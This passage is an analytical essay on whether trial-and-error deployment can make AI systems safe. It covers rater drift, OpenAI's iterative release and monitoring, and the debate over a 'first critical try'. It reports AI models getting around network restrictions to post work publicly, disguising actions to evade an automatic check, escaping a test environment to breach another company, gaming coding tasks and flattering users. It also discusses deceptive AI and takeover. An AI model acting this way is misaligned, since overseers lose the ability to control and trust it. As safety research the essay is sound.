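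The developers needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, a process Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted new criteria after seeing an unexpected kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs they required this of only most names. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One developer twice marked down an output despite not thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

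The developers may have changed "every" to "most" because they found that an occasional common noun did no harm, or because they lowered their standard to what the model could manage. The same doubt applies to TRW's customer, which accepted a four-second response after learning what a one-second response would cost.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting the criteria to the particular outputs they saw. They compare the process to a court, where new cases keep reopening old definitions. But each session lasted at most 75 minutes. None of the developers was grading their own product, and none went on to use the checks. Someone who had to live with the results might settle on a standard sooner.

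Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested a system tuned to one round of judgements. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate AI-generated research ideas along with one idea written by a person. They then adjusted how the system chose ideas to match those ratings. Usually a few weeks later, the researchers rated a second batch of AI ideas and the same human-written idea again. The second batch seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once Zhang and colleagues allowed for the change in how the researchers rated the human-written idea.

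That idea's average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so the study is weak evidence that standards moved in any particular direction. It is better evidence that a single rating is unreliable, because one researcher's score for the same idea would have to change by more than four points before anyone could be confident that the researcher had changed their mind.

A much larger study did find a consistent direction. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. It used only the 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which neither model had changed over the period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and the average share over the whole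 period was 17.1 percent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that appeared often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

The rise also showed up in repeated votes from the same network address, so harsher newcomers can't fully explain it. Chen and colleagues think people judged these models against the better ones that kept appearing. The researchers couldn't see the text of the questions, so they had to rely on topic and difficulty labels to rule out that people were asking harder ones.

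In 2024, though, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People's choices between two answers stayed stable while their standard for an acceptable answer rose. This is reassuring for RLHF as Christiano and colleagues designed it, because it learns from comparisons, but less so for a developer deciding when a system is good enough to release. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some old models unchanged and having people judge them alongside new ones. When the researchers used other models' pairs to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

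### Where rating differs from trying a prototype

A rater usually judges an answer without acting on it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their own conversations with language models over two weeks and then reconsidered the ratings. Some changed their minds after trying the advice, for example by cooking from a recipe, or after checking it against other sources. The warehouse manager also changed her mind when she placed a real order. A study of eight people is too small to show how often this happens.

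Raters also can't judge what they can't see, or speak for everyone a system affects. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for straining the motors from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip can't see the strain. The owner of a real robot would notice it when the motors wore out. With a chatbot, the people affected may not be in the conversation. Someone who asks for a convincing fake restaurant review may give the answer top marks, but the restaurant's owner doesn't get to rate it.

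The largest difference is in how the judgement is used. When the manager objected that she had already promised some of the stock, the programmer understood why the list was wrong and could fix every part with the same problem. A rater in Christiano and colleagues' experiments could only say which clip was better, and the reward model had to infer the reason. Training then favours whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that the reward model overrates. A system trained on approval can therefore become more pleasing without becoming more useful, which a warehouse screen doesn't do by itself. Zhang and colleagues mention an update after which OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with its users too readily. Some critics fear that training on approval teaches a system to hide its faults.

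So a high score from raters is closer to passing verification than to passing validation. To learn whether the system meets people's needs, developers have to watch people use it for real work, and they have to decide how many people to expose to it while they learn.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI argues for what it calls iterative deployment, in which developers release AI systems step by step and use what they learn from each release to correct the system and prepare the next release. In a 2023 post about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI "generally smarter than humans", OpenAI proposed learning from less powerful versions first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations.

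OpenAI wrote that it was very difficult to plan "in a vacuum", partly justifying gradual release on the grounds that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Brooks had made much the same argument about software clients. In April 2023 Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, recommended "early and frequent contact with reality", in remarks quoted on the programmer Willison's blog. He suggested that a company could release successive snapshots from a single training run instead of occasional large upgrades. If something went wrong after a small step, developers would have fewer changes to check for the cause.

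OpenAI's other reason was that people, governments and institutions need time to understand what AI systems do, adjust the economy to them and regulate them. OpenAI thought they should work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". Part of what an AI system must do or avoid depends on laws and workplace rules that nobody has written yet, and people may only see the need for these once the system is in use. Berry similarly observed that businesses develop new needs as they come to depend on their software. On this view, a company that kept improving a system in private until it seemed perfect would leave everybody else to cope with all the changes at once.

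OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that when the company held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, it expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break with everything before it. In that case, extra caution with weak systems would be the only available practice for AGI. By 2025 the company had come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which would mean that developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. It is disputed whether progress is that continuous. OpenAI itself called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

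OpenAI also earns money from releases, so its view of safety suits its business. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at what the company says would make it stop releasing models. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. In 2025 it said that instead of generally releasing a model with unacceptable risks, it could test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had developed.

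OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing systems step by step, which are that use reveals faults and that the public gets time to adapt. A company can also learn about a system's faults by letting its own staff use it, but that gives the public no time to adapt. The case OpenAI has described in most detail involved internal use, so it bears only on the first reason.

### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

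OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) concerns an unreleased general-purpose model designed to work without supervision for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company allowed limited internal use of the model and monitored it, and during this time the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed.

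Earlier models generally stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier. This one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, the model was told to report its results on a public benchmark only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's rules called for public submissions. The model followed those rules, got around restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside sites, and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries credit its idea. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but OpenAI could not make the idea private again.

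In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When an automatic check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. OpenAI's controls were designed to approve or block one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself even though the user would have rejected the whole sequence.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built new evaluations from the failures it had observed. It found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can pause a session to ask the user to look. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

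To test the monitor, OpenAI put the model back into a few situations where it had misbehaved, though the company acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same behaviour each time. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company classed the ones they missed as low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It kept adjusting the monitor, whose first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted people more than necessary.

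The episode supports the conclusion that OpenAI's tests at the time missed something that limited use then revealed. OpenAI drew a broader conclusion, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. An engineer who prefers to specify first could reply that a model built to work for days obviously needed tests that lasted for days, and that careful analysis would have shown this. As with the promised stock, someone who read both documents beforehand could also have noticed the conflict between the user's instruction and the benchmark's rules. The disguised attempt to get past the check would probably have been harder to foresee on paper.

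All of this comes from OpenAI, the company whose model misbehaved. It does not report how many people used the model, how many failures there were, or what share of them the new monitor missed. Its severity ratings are also questionable. One action rated "low-severity" was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. A rating based on what the command could have done might have been higher.

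Outsiders now have some means of checking OpenAI's safety claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will examine, among other things, the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert its safeguards during internal use. In the same week California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents involving a loss of control.

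In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), critics say the assessors would have far less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

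The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but came to the same conclusion about their access. Under the terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

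### Small audiences, monitoring and thresholds

Iterative deployment, as OpenAI defends it, depends on limits that keep early mistakes small. A company could misuse the idea by releasing everything and waiting for complaints.

A small first audience can find common faults before they affect many people, but it will usually miss rare ones. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 sessions. If 50 employees each run four sessions a day for ten days, they will run 2,000 sessions and have about an 86 percent chance of encountering it. If the company had immediately released the system to a public that ran a million sessions a day, about 1,000 sessions would have gone wrong on the first day. But the employees would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in ten million sessions, which the public would encounter within a couple of weeks.

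Releasing a model to a small group can still be risky. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, the risk rises when a model moves from research to internal use, because employees may connect it to the internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. Few people use the model at this stage, but each can give it more access than an ordinary customer could.

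Monitoring is meant to catch trouble at every stage. OpenAI has tested its expanded monitoring system on a much more serious failure than those in its July account. That same month, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the record of the attack through the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

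The people who built those monitors already knew what kind of attack they wanted to catch, so a new incident is a better test. In September, a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network settings. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

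Detecting a problem helps only if somebody can then stop the system. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes OpenAI's central stop control. Before a model produces any output for a research task, the software running it must request permission from the control service. If staff or the monitor have stopped the task, the service denies the request, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If the service breaks down, it blocks all requests from research on the most advanced models until it is working again. After the September incident, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

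Stopping an AI system or rolling it back to an earlier version cannot recall what it has already sent out, as the public benchmark submission showed. Developers therefore also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra safeguards before anyone goes further. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

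Thresholds apply Boehm and Turner's idea of criticality, since the more harm a failure could do, the more a team has to settle before anyone uses the product. But thresholds can only cover dangers that somebody has listed, and they depend on the company's own judgement. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

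Other companies have adopted similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready, and to run evaluations at set times, such as during training, before deployment and after it. OpenAI has since moved closer to the approach of engineers who write specifications first. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, like those that SafeScrum teams write for industrial systems, but OpenAI admits it cannot yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

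### Catching misalignment and trying again

*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an essay by Samuel Bowman on Anthropic's alignment blog, proposes a way to get a better model after stopping one that is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour or aims depart from what its developers intended. Bowman thought Anthropic was unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given training method would work, but he expected to be able to catch failures and correct them. He compared the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

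Developers following his plan would train a model with the usual methods, including human feedback, and audit it at several points during training. The audits would include searching the model's internal workings for signs of hidden aims and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit found a warning sign, the developers would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They would release a model only once the warning signs had stopped, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change the plan and explain as well as they could why alignment seemed out of reach.

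Bowman gave a modest example. In tests, partly trained versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 showed signs of gaming their coding tasks, scoring well without doing the work properly. The developers adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They released the model anyway because they judged the release worthwhile on balance.

The plan works only if the loop ends after a fairly small number of attempts and a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. No single test is reliable enough to guarantee this, so Bowman wanted about half a dozen that work in different ways. Six tests that each missed a third of misaligned models would together miss only about one in 700 if their mistakes were unrelated, but still a third if they all missed the same models.

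Repeating the loop weakens the tests. Let p be the chance that an attempt produces a misaligned model, and m the chance that the tests miss it. If aligned models always pass, the chance that a model which has passed is misaligned is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

Suppose the tests miss one misaligned model in 100. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, developers will need about two attempts to get a model that passes, and that model has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If 99 percent of attempts produce a misaligned model, they will need about 50 attempts, and the model that passes has about a 50 percent chance of being misaligned. Developers who needed 50 attempts should therefore trust a pass much less than developers who needed two, even though they used the same tests. The real risk could be higher, because developers change the training in response to what a test found, and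 this may teach the model to avoid the test instead of removing the fault.

Bowman acknowledged this problem. He thought that developers with excellent versions of every test might run the loop thousands of times without undermining the tests, but that with only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could undermine them. He also wanted researchers who knew all the tests to deliberately build misaligned models and try to get them past the tests. If they succeeded, developers would know the tests were inadequate, but if they failed, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in so many other ways.

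In April 2025 Bowman wrote that essentially no model had yet become misaligned by accident in a way that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. A year later, OpenAI's long-running model got past the company's existing tests, but longer and more varied tests might have caught it, so the case doesn't clearly contradict him. He limited his claim to early AGI systems, with roughly the abilities of a human expert. He expected the plan to start failing with systems that reason much better than people do, because existing methods might no longer align them and they might find ways past the tests that no human tester had thought of. He hoped that by then developers could hand much of the safety research to the earlier systems, which they would have had to align by trial and error.

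## The case that trial and error fails for advanced AI

Bowman's plan works only if developers notice when an attempt has gone wrong and survive to make another. Some researchers expect one or both conditions to fail with advanced AI. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a general version of this argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, he wrote, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again until it works. If that loop works for AI too, developers will probably find and fix whatever is dangerous. He concluded that a catastrophe is most likely in futures where the loop fails, and he wanted safety researchers to concentrate on those.

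This helps researchers decide where to look, but it doesn't show how much danger there is. Suppose the loop works in nine futures out of ten, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and breaks in the tenth, which has a 50 percent chance. The tenth future then accounts for about 85 percent of the risk, though the total risk is only about 6 percent. Wentworth also holds a much stronger view, that relying on the loop to align AGI will almost certainly fail. To support that, he needs to identify specific ways the loop could break.

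Two of these breakdowns were already familiar. An AI's abilities might grow so suddenly that the first system to have the new ones must be safe straight away. Or an AI might behave well to deceive its developers, who then can't find the problem by watching it. Wentworth thought these were the most obviously dangerous breakdowns, but considered some more ordinary ones more robust.

### Training problems out of sight

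He imagines a software executive who worries about the error messages on his dashboard. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the messages and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The developers soon stop their software from reporting the errors it detects. Customers run into as many faults as before, and eventually more, because nobody at the company can see them.

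Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, with people's ratings in place of the error count. It removes some real faults, but raters consistently overlook certain mistakes, and training favours those mistakes even if the system is too simple to intend deception. He called RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because it makes the remaining problems harder to see.

The executive's mistake was to reward people based on the same number he used to find faults. If he had also counted customers' complaints, and paid nobody for reducing them, he would have noticed the silent failures. AI developers can likewise keep some tests out of training, though Bowman acknowledged that repeated retraining weakens those tests.

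Organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived this, Wentworth argues, because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. Organisations also tend to fail before their hidden problems become that dangerous. A company that conceals its faults loses customers or ends up in court, and its employees find other jobs. An AI system that many businesses depend on would be harder to let fail.

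Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth had divided the possibilities too sharply into futures where the loop works and futures where it doesn't. He argued that training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so the loop can work partially. If survival depends on how well it works, better training methods might improve it enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the faults their customers can see even without extra research on RLHF, so that research would matter only in the narrow range of futures where commercial effort alone fell just short. Ngo thought that range was wide enough to matter, and that finding failures early could also lead researchers to better techniques.

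Neither had a way to measure the range. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model looks more like Ngo's description, because the new safeguards caught more of the unwanted actions than before, but not all. That experience can't show whether the loop works well enough for systems that could do much more harm.

### Not knowing what to look for

Developers can also miss a problem that nobody has hidden. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never asks whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb, and running the generator gives him no reason to ask. The model would have told him if he had asked, but nothing in his request prompts it to mention the risk.

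A hazard analyst of the kind SafeScrum teams rely on would probably have asked about explosions at the start. Wentworth's story about a medieval lord is harder to answer. An enemy's technologist piles dung over a pit, runs water through it and mixes what comes out with coal and brimstone, which looks to the lord like a ritual. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to judge between them, however long they argue. To test their claims, he would have to make the powder himself, following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't yet trust.

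Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, takes a different view of checking in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that in nearly every area of research and development it is much easier to check a proposal than to come up with one. The lord could settle the matter by burning a pinch of the powder, but he doesn't know how large a pinch is safe. A developer testing an AI with unfamiliar abilities may not know how large a test is safe either.

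Some harms take too long to show up in a test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its effects on people's minds appeared only after decades of widespread use. This example is weaker than Wentworth suggests, because people already knew that lead was poisonous when refiners began adding it, and part of the failure was a refusal to act on that danger.

Hiring experts is of limited help, because a developer who can't tell when an expert is wrong can't learn to choose better experts by trial and error. People who know little about software struggle to tell good engineers from bad ones, and Wentworth thinks the same is true of most fields.

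### Persuading a voter and helping one decide

Wentworth took from Christiano the failure of trial and error that he considered most fundamental. In a 2019 essay, Christiano described someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice. This person can try many ways of persuading Bob and keep the ones that work. But if the aim is to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error alone doesn't help, because Bob may report that he is convinced whether he was well advised or cleverly manipulated.

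Christiano thought trial and error could achieve any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. Reducing reported crime is such a goal, but actually preventing crime is much harder to measure. He expected AI systems to become so good at pursuing measurable goals that meeting them would no longer mean achieving what people wanted. Police could reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to follow. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

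Wentworth concluded from this that alignment differs from other engineering, where people usually have a good idea of what they want. In alignment, he argued, finding out what people want is a central problem, and trial and error isn't enough to solve it.

Many software engineers would not recognise this picture of other kinds of engineering. Brooks's clients did not know what they wanted, and the warehouse manager found out by trial and error. She could do this because, as IKIWISI assumes, she recognised a bad result when she saw it or had to place an order with it. She also had a check that did not depend on her judgement, because the bolts would run out on Thursday whatever she thought of the screen.

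Bob has no such check. If somebody has manipulated him, the judgement he would use to notice it has already changed. Users can therefore discover what they want by trial and error only if the product leaves their judgement reasonably intact. A warehouse screen mostly does, but a system trained to win approval in conversation may not. So Wentworth's argument is strongest for AI systems that advise or influence people, and weaker for tasks where mistakes can be detected without relying on anyone's opinion, as when a program crashes.

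### The first critical try

Developers might also see an error clearly but have no chance to correct it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if that try failed, no one would be alive to correct the error.

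Yudkowsky did not think alignment was impossible. He wrote that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, researchers would find out which ideas worked. He expected them to have neither, because he thought five other developers would be able to destroy the world within about two years of the first.

He also doubted that practice on weaker systems would prepare anyone for superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), because many of its alignment problems would not appear in the weaker systems. He expected, for example, that an AI would deliberately look more aligned than it is. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, then around half of the alignment problems will appear only after AI systems have started deceiving the people who study them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them,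 succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked on superintelligence.

Christiano disputed that conclusion. He wrote that researchers can study deception in advance, and if they fail to solve it, the later problems make no difference because humanity has already lost. If they solve it, they can study the later problems in systems that no longer deceive them. The order of the problems therefore hardly changes the overall chance of success.

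He agreed with Yudkowsky that there would be a critical try, but disagreed that researchers could learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. They already had toy models of alignment failures to work on. He worried that companies would probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late. He thought this made the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for scientists.

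In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the time Before an AI could kill everyone from the time After, when it must never try because it would succeed. Developers have to align it Before, and the alignment has to hold After. In a passage from the book's online notes, quoted in the comments on computer scientist Boaz Barak's post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine someone who is considering making a colleague dictator of the country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. The colleague may behave well only because the townspeople can still deny him the job. Developers could likewise stage a fake opportunity for an AI to take over, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how it changes as it grows more capable.

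Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed the first time when they understand what they are doing. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a supplement to the book, describes the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. A difference of slightly more than half a percent in neutron growth per generation separates a useful reactor from one that explodes. Fermi pulled out a control rod a little at a time, comparing the readings with his predictions, and stopped when each generation of neutrons was 0.06 percent larger than the one before. He knew he had to end these small trials because he, Leo Szilard and their team had already worked out the rules, which served as a specification. AI developers can also run trials, but they have no theory of comparable accuracy.

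### When a critical try need not arise

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that having to get something right the first time is not always worrying. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water gets no second try if it contains deadly poison, but it almost certainly doesn't. People landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer situations that were similar enough. The difficulty with AI would come from being unable to practise this way, for instance because the systems were working against the people studying them.

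Carlsmith tied the critical try to what he and others call a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Before an AI has this ability, people can rely on its being too weak to succeed. Afterwards, they have to rely on its motives. He distinguished four kinds of advantage:

| Kind | What could disempower humanity | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
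| Coordination | Several agents acting together | Depend less on AI agents to restrain one another, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seeking power within a short time, without coordinating | Very difficult, since the agents need no contact |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seeking power over a longer time, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

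Carlsmith thought it plausible that no single AI would ever be able to take over on its own, and urged people to work towards that. But the obvious way to restrain one very capable agent is to use others, and together those agents might be able to take over. Even if they couldn't communicate, a war or one agent's visible attempt to seize power could give many of them a reason to act at the same time. If two agents escape from their developers six months apart, people may have regained control before the second escape, but they may not have if the escapes are a few days apart.

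There may also be no clear first occasion when an AI could take over because, as Carlsmith noted, the probability that an attempt succeeds might rise gradually from one system to the next. Some critics say that "last try" would be a better name, because developers will have tried to align many general AI systems by then. They are right about the history, since current models are already fairly general, but this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point that nobody gets to correct a failure on that try.

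### Whether gradual progress gives more tries

Clara Collier argued in *More Was Possible*, her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this, arguing that the book is about a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world, so an attempt with a weaker system is only practice. Collier replied that the two sides probably disagreed about whether gradual progress means more than one shot.

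Barak sides with Collier. He argues that as AI systems improve, a society that uses them also gets better at defending itself and at studying how to control AI. He called the division into Before and After "anti empirical" because no evidence from today's systems seems able to change its defenders' minds.

In the comments on his post, an alignment researcher extended the story of the mock dictator. Because AI systems are already doing real work, the colleague would actually serve as mayor of a town, then run a province, and then a country. He would have to hide his intentions perfectly in every job while still making mistakes at everything else, which the researcher found very unlikely. If developers failed, the researcher expected them to have had many chances and missed them all.

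Another commenter replied that developers could fix every scheme they caught and still miss one. An AI might briefly consider a takeover, see that it can't win yet and drop the idea. Developers would find out whether their monitoring catches this only when the AI had a real opportunity. To do this repeatedly without anyone noticing, the AI would have to be patient and careful from early on. OpenAI's long-running model was neither patient nor careful when it disguised its attempt to get past a check and left a record that staff could study. But this shows only that some systems get caught, since any that did not would be missing from the evidence.

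*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes replacing the single leap with many small ones, in which developers build an AI they can trust with year-long research tasks, then ask it to build one they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Bowman similarly hoped to hand safety research to earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that an AI able to solve the problem would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving the problem.

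### An estimate of 11 percent

Max Harms tried to put rough numbers on Wentworth's list in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He imagined a human-level AI, running in thousands of copies, that usually accepts correction in situations resembling its training. A very cautious team under a wise leader would improve it step by step until it accepted correction everywhere. Like Wentworth, Harms thought the plan was reckless and would probably fail, but they disagreed about whether anyone could already know that it would fail.

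Harms combined Wentworth's five breakdowns into three. He put the chance of disaster at 25 percent for a sudden jump in capabilities, 50 percent for deception and hidden problems, and 70 percent for confusion about what to aim for or how to measure it. The chance of avoiding all three is then

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11

He described this as thinking out loud. The grouping alone matters a good deal, because five separate breakdowns, each with an even chance of happening, would have left about a 3 percent chance of avoiding them all.

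Multiplying is correct if each figure is the chance of failure for a team that has already avoided the earlier dangers. Harms wrote that he was "ignoring other things biting first", which doesn't settle whether he meant this. If he meant the overall chance of each failure, the result depends on how far the failures overlap. With his figures, the probability of success could then be anywhere from 0 percent, if every project failed because of at least one of the three dangers, to 30 percent, if confusion also ruined every project that the other two ruined.

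Some overlap is likely, because an AI whose thinking is very alien would make all three dangers worse. Suppose half of possible projects face an easy version of the problem, with failure chances of 5, 20 and 45 percent, and half face a hard version, with 45, 80 and 95 percent. The averages are still 25, 50 and 70 percent. But the easy projects succeed about 42 percent of the time and the hard ones less than 1 percent, so the overall success rate is about 21 percent, nearly twice Harms's estimate.

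The dangers can also make one another worse. A team confused about what it wants is less likely to catch a deceptive AI, and a sudden jump in ability would make the deception harder to detect. If Harms judged each danger as though the other two were absent, his figures are too low and the chance of success is under 11 percent. Treating the dangers as independent is therefore unsound, and whether 11 percent is too high or too low depends on what he meant by his figures. Multiplying the figures also leaves out the different ways people might succeed. Christiano has pointed out that hopes for alignment, like fears about it, can be alternatives to one another.

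Harms expected an AI trained to accept correction to search its own thoughts for schemes and report them. Wentworth objected that training can reward only reports that sound like the result of a search, and that faking a search may be easier than doing one. Harms compared the AI to an algebra student who keeps passing harder tests, each of which is some evidence that the student understands. Wentworth replied that people who rely on such indirect evidence usually misunderstand what they are measuring, and would often do better to ignore the evidence. He wrote that fields avoid this mistake when enough customers can recognise a problem themselves.

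That is too strong as a general rule, since developers often learn from imperfect tests. But if he is right about deceptive AI, and the chance of disaster from deception is 90 percent instead of 50, Harms's product falls from 11 percent to about 2 percent.

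## Whether use reveals the errors that matter

Developers who learn from use can correct only the errors that somebody notices. Wentworth expected the most dangerous AI errors to go unnoticed, while OpenAI argues that real use exposes errors that tests miss. Some errors go unnoticed only because they are rare, and most of the dispute about those can be settled by calculation.

### How rare a failure a trial can show

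Suppose an AI system fails badly once in every 100,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 1 percent chance of including at least one such failure (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000). If the public then uses the system a million times a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to decide how much a clean trial, one without failures, should reassure anyone. If n independent uses produce no failures, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To derive the rule, find the failure rate p at which a clean trial would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

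(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A thousand uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 333. A system just under that limit could fail about 3,000 times a day at a million daily uses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 uses without a failure.

The rule assumes that people in the trial use the system as the public will, and that somebody notices every failure. If testers notice only one failure in ten, they need ten times as many uses, or three million. If they never recognise the failure, no number of uses is enough. A prototype gets far fewer trial uses than any of these figures, which may be one reason the prototyped programs at UCLA scored lowest on robustness.

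Engineers who write specifications first can partly avoid this problem, because a hazard analyst can anticipate failures. Supporters of gradual release can reply that analysts overlook things and that ten failures a day will soon produce complaints, but users will complain only if they dislike the failures.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

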